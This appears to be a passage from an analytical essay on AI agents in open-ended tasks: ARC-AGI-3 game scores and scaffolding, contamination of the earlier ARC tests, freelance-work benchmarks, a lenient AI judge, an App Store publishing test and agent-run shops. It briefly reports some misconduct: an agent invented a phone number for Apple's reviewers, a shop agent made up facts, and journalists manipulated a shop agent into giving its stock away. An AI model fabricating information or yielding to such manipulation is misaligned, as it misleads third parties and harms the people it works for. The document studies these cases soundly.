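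How much a general evaluator would help depends on how early it could detect a mistake. Searching takes far less work when each step can be checked than when only the finished result can, as with Simon's defective safe, which clicks at each correct setting. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations saw finished drafts, long after the agents had committed to a weak approach.

If developers can build a reliable evaluator of research, the search view becomes much more plausible. A system could then start many projects, drop the bad ones early and start over when necessary, which the shadow agents failed to do. The evaluator would still have to recognize good ideas that most researchers dislike, as many doctors disliked Semmelweis's.

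If AI systems can't improve AI without a score, people will have to keep choosing the problems and deciding when an answer is good enough. Search could still greatly speed up AI research, because much of the work between those decisions can be scored, but it would be hard to call this a route to AGI by search alone. The failure wouldn't be enough to establish the strong open-world view either, because the lack of an evaluator in 2026 doesn't show that no algorithm could ever supply one.

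Researchers could test the AI reviewers by giving them good and bad papers on the same questions, rewritten in a similar style. Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced two of the bad papers, and the original papers could serve as the good ones. If the reviewers reliably preferred the better papers, a search could use them to decide when to start over. If the search still produced nothing worth publishing after many attempts, the lack of an evaluator would no longer be a good explanation for the failure.

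## How do AI agents do in unfamiliar environments and paid work?

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations received a question and had to decide what would make a good answer. Many situations come with less guidance. A newcomer to a game may not know its goal, and a shopkeeper has to decide what to sell, what to charge and whom to trust. If AI agents can act only on options that people have laid out for them, they should do worse on tasks that leave more open.

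### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come with no explanation. In one of them, labeled tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out by trying things which shape it controls, what the other shapes do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the tricks of earlier ones.

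The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The games contain no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go", so players need little beyond a basic grasp of objects, shapes, motion and purposeful behavior. The designers avoided similarities to existing games and checked that a program making a million random moves could not beat any level after the first.

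An agent's score depends on how many moves it needs. If h is the number of moves a typical successful person takes to finish a level and a is the number the agent takes, the agent's score for that level, in the notation of *Schema* (2026), is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game, an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%.

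The scoring counts only moves in the game, and an agent can think for any length of time between them. The scoring therefore penalizes blind trial and error, but not searching through a model of the game that the agent has built itself.

The foundation says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. But *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

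### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% that spring. Scores then rose quickly, as the dated list in ARC Prize's *Results* shows. The table gives scores on games that ARC Prize has not published.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
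|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted setup gives a model a better memory. On the standard setup, a model has to write down anything it will need later. OpenAI found in July that the official test program discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The program also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off.

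Neither change gives the model any information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made the same distinction in his response. He ruled out test programs built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so I think the adapted setup allows a fairer comparison with them.

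Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best standard score. This is the kind of large gain that the moderate open-world view predicted for systems that can keep learning after training, although the model's weights never changed and everything it learned about a game was in its record of playing it.

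On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's staff found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

### What the player worked out

GPT-6 Astra did this by keeping notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game, recording where things were, how they behaved and which moves to make in what order. For one game it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each step refers to a mechanism of a certain color. When researchers also let it run code, it wrote a program to find paths through the maze in tu93. It then added rules for combat, followed by a model of the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on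 the screen.

Jaeger didn't expect machines to create new representations like these any time soon. Nobody had told the model that a group of colored cells was a patrol. It had learned what a patrol is in training, but the human testers also knew this before they played, and a large part of playing the game is recognizing a patrol in moving squares.

GPT-6 Astra also worked in two steps, which together fit both sides of the debate. It first had to find a description of the game, as proponents of the open-world view say an agent must. It could then search within that description for a winning sequence of moves.

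However, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 fixed every move, rule and winning condition and merely kept most of them secret. ARC Prize says the games are closed-ended and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but says nobody knows how robust its symbolic models are, and expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

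### What happened to the earlier tests

The first two ARC tests, which use static puzzles made of colored grids, are a reason to be careful about high scores. The winner of a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations. This approach, a nearly pure example of the search view, then stalled. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts AI performance below 20% until 2024, the year of o3's breakthrough.

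ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the first test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, but the best entry in that year's contest, which limits computing power, scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score a year later was 91.25%.

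The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that leading models had already been trained on puzzles like those in its test. A developer can ask a model to generate similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, few puzzles in the test would be unfamiliar. As evidence, the foundation cites Gemini 3, which in its reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC puzzles use for those numbers. The prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colors.

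Some models do well on the puzzles and very badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. A model that can find the rule behind a still picture evidently can't always find the rules of a game, although poor memory in the standard setup could explain some of the difference.

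### Paid work

Freelance clients say what they want but usually not how to make it, and they can't always say in advance what would be good enough. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) turned 240 freelance projects into a test, buying most of them from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis, and half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's.

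The researchers first tried giving the judges detailed checklists. These often failed, especially for design, because a piece of work could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The final judgment is therefore a single decision about the whole project.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

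These gains are remarkable, but Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that needed physical labor, contact with other people or a long wait to see the result, so 41.3% isn't the share of all freelance work that AI can take over. In ordinary freelance work, finding out what the client wants can be the hardest part.

### Why projects still fail

Much of the failed work looks good until someone examines it closely. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety says a client would have rejected all three Fable 5 projects it presents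 as examples. Fable 5.2 may no longer have some of these faults.

How long a job takes a person doesn't predict whether a model will fail at it. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Agents are still poor at operating professional software through its windows and menus. This specific skill gap need not reflect an inability to think of options.

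The same weakness makes it hard to automate the judging. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on work by earlier models roughly matched the human judges' 3.3%. On GPT-5.5's work, the AI judge passed 17.9% of projects while the human judges passed 6.25%, so at most about a third of the projects it passed could have met the human judges' standard. A search that used this judge to evaluate its results would mostly keep work that clients would reject.

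An imperfect critic can still help. The center had a second agent review each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the results, as the search view predicts. The AI judge was too lenient, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could tell better work from worse.

Epoch AI, a research organization, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average in October. A month later, in tests that Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models, including those two, met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3,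 so Marcus's expectation has held up so far.

### Leaving the test room

Freelance projects come with a brief, and the agent works on a computer that the testers control. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, describe a kind of test that gives up more of this control. They use five loose criteria to identify an open-world evaluation:

- **Openness:** the agent acts in the real world rather than in a sealed-off copy.
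- **Length:** the task would take a person days or weeks.
- **Number of tasks:** there is one task or a handful, not hundreds.
- **Human intervention:** people may help when the agent hits an obstacle.
- **Method:** researchers study the record of what the agent did instead of relying on an average score.

A test doesn't have to meet all five. Carlini's experiment at Anthropic, in which Claude wrote a C compiler, took place in a sealed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was a single long task that people judged in detail.

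They think ordinary benchmarks can overstate what AI can do. A benchmark task has to be precise enough for a machine to score, and developers can train a model on anything that precise. Benchmarks also leave out the complications of real situations. But benchmarks can understate ability too. An agent that could do the rest of a job may fail only because it can't pass a website's check that it is human. Running a long, expensive attempt hundreds of times is also impractical, so benchmarks tend to miss what an agent can do with a large budget and some help.

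For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the code than in the other requirements, such as signing certificates, a published privacy policy, Apple's forms and human review. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

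The agent made two important errors. It lost track of where to find the login details it had received, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, so a test that recorded only whether the app was published would have missed this. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

The experiment cost about $1,000, of which writing and submitting the app took about $25. Most of the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Without being asked, the agent identified this waste and found a cheaper way to work. This is a small example of an agent choosing a useful subgoal in service of a goal set by people.

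One success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. Agents with internet access may also find much of the solution there, and publishing an app is well documented. Kapoor and colleagues offer the result as an early warning of what agents might soon do at scale, and it is good evidence for that.

### Agents that run shops

Running a shop is a more open-ended task, because the manager has to keep finding things to do. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up facts and excessive discounts.

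In a second phase, newer models did much better, reportedly making a profit every week. But *Wall Street Journal* staff who set out to manipulate the agent talked it into giving everything away. Andon Labs has since given an agent named Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna chooses the products, designs the brand and hires human employees.

Profit gives such an agent a score, but the score arrives slowly and doesn't identify which decision was wrong. The agent easily thought of things to do, but had trouble recognizing that a customer's story was a trick or that a generous discount would ruin the business. It failed to judge what mattered, a problem closer to a lack of what Jaeger and colleagues call relevance realization than to a shortage of options. The improvement between the two phases suggests that such judgment can get better, though the journalists showed that much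 was still missing.

### Robots in other people's homes

Wozniak's coffee test is meant to capture how well a robot copes with a strange home that nobody has prepared for it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can already do much of the work in driving and warehouse jobs, but little of the work in nursing or general repair, even under highly controlled conditions.

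The person with the leaking ceiling therefore shouldn't expect a robot to mend it soon. This fits the open-world view, but we can't tell from it whether the robot would struggle to think of the cork or to push it into the hole. If robots can't do a repair even in a room arranged for them, unfamiliar surroundings can't be the only obstacle.

Robots' planning may improve before their dexterity does. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. To find out how well such gains carry over to homes, researchers would have to test the same robot on the same chores in homes that were in its training data and in homes that were not. A small difference between the two scores would be much better evidence of generality than a high score in either setting.

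### What produced the gains?

Agents may have become better at working out their options in unfamiliar situations. They may also have trained on a wider range of similar tasks, so fewer situations are unfamiliar. Or people may have built better scaffolding, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and working methods.

Researchers can measure the effect of scaffolding by keeping the model the same and changing what surrounds it, and the effect can be large. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a compressed open model that reached 75.56% on a contest leaderboard without internet access. The model tested guesses about each game in short bursts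 of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder credits many design and training choices together rather than any one of them.

Scaffolding can also contain much of its builders' intelligence. A program that only replays human moves scores 100% on the public games. In the foundation's early tests, a hand-built system raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. It is therefore useful to distinguish scaffolding that helps only with tasks its designers had in mind from scaffolding that also helps with tasks they had never seen. Keeping a model's own reasoning is the second kind, since it would help with almost any long task.

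Scaffolding can't explain everything, because a newer model did clearly better with roughly the same scaffolding. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and summaries. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the same kind of help, on unpublished games that the foundation designed to be considerably harder.

It is much harder to tell whether GPT-6 Astra was better at handling unfamiliar games or had been trained on similar ones. OpenAI could have generated thousands of small puzzle games for training, as the ARC Prize Foundation thinks developers did with the earlier puzzles. The unpublished games were designed to differ from the public ones, so such training would help less, but it could still help. In the spring, the foundation argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, remains tied to a model's knowledge and to fields where a machine can check the answers. The rapid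 gains since then weaken the claim that efficient adaptation was far out of reach, but training on similar games could explain them, in which case they would not refute the foundation's argument about reasoning.

*DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five public ARC-AGI-3 games in text, copying their logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, completed every level of all five. The copies were not exact, and the official score also depends on the number of moves, but the result suggests that a model from early 2026 could already discover a game's hidden rules when the state of the game was easy to read. Some of the later rise in scores may therefore reflect better handling of large grids and long histories rather than a new ability to work out options.

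The gap between games and paid work supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3 but succeeded on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. The gap would probably be smaller if Astra had a fully general ability to handle new tasks, although the projects also require software skills and design judgment that the games don't. Fable 5.2 improved across a wider range of tasks. It more than doubled its predecessor's scores on both freelance work and simulated robotics. A more general ability could explain this, but so could training on both kinds of task.

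To separate these two explanations, researchers could give one model three sets of tasks, using the same scaffolding for each. The first set would resemble tasks in its training data, the second would have new rules in a familiar format, and the third would have both new rules and a new format. The new tasks would have to be created after the model was trained, and the developer would have to help check what it had practiced on. People would also try all three sets, to show whether the third was harder in general. A model that relied on practice should fall much further behind people on the third set than on the first. If it didn't, it would be hard to argue that it was only repeating what it had learned.
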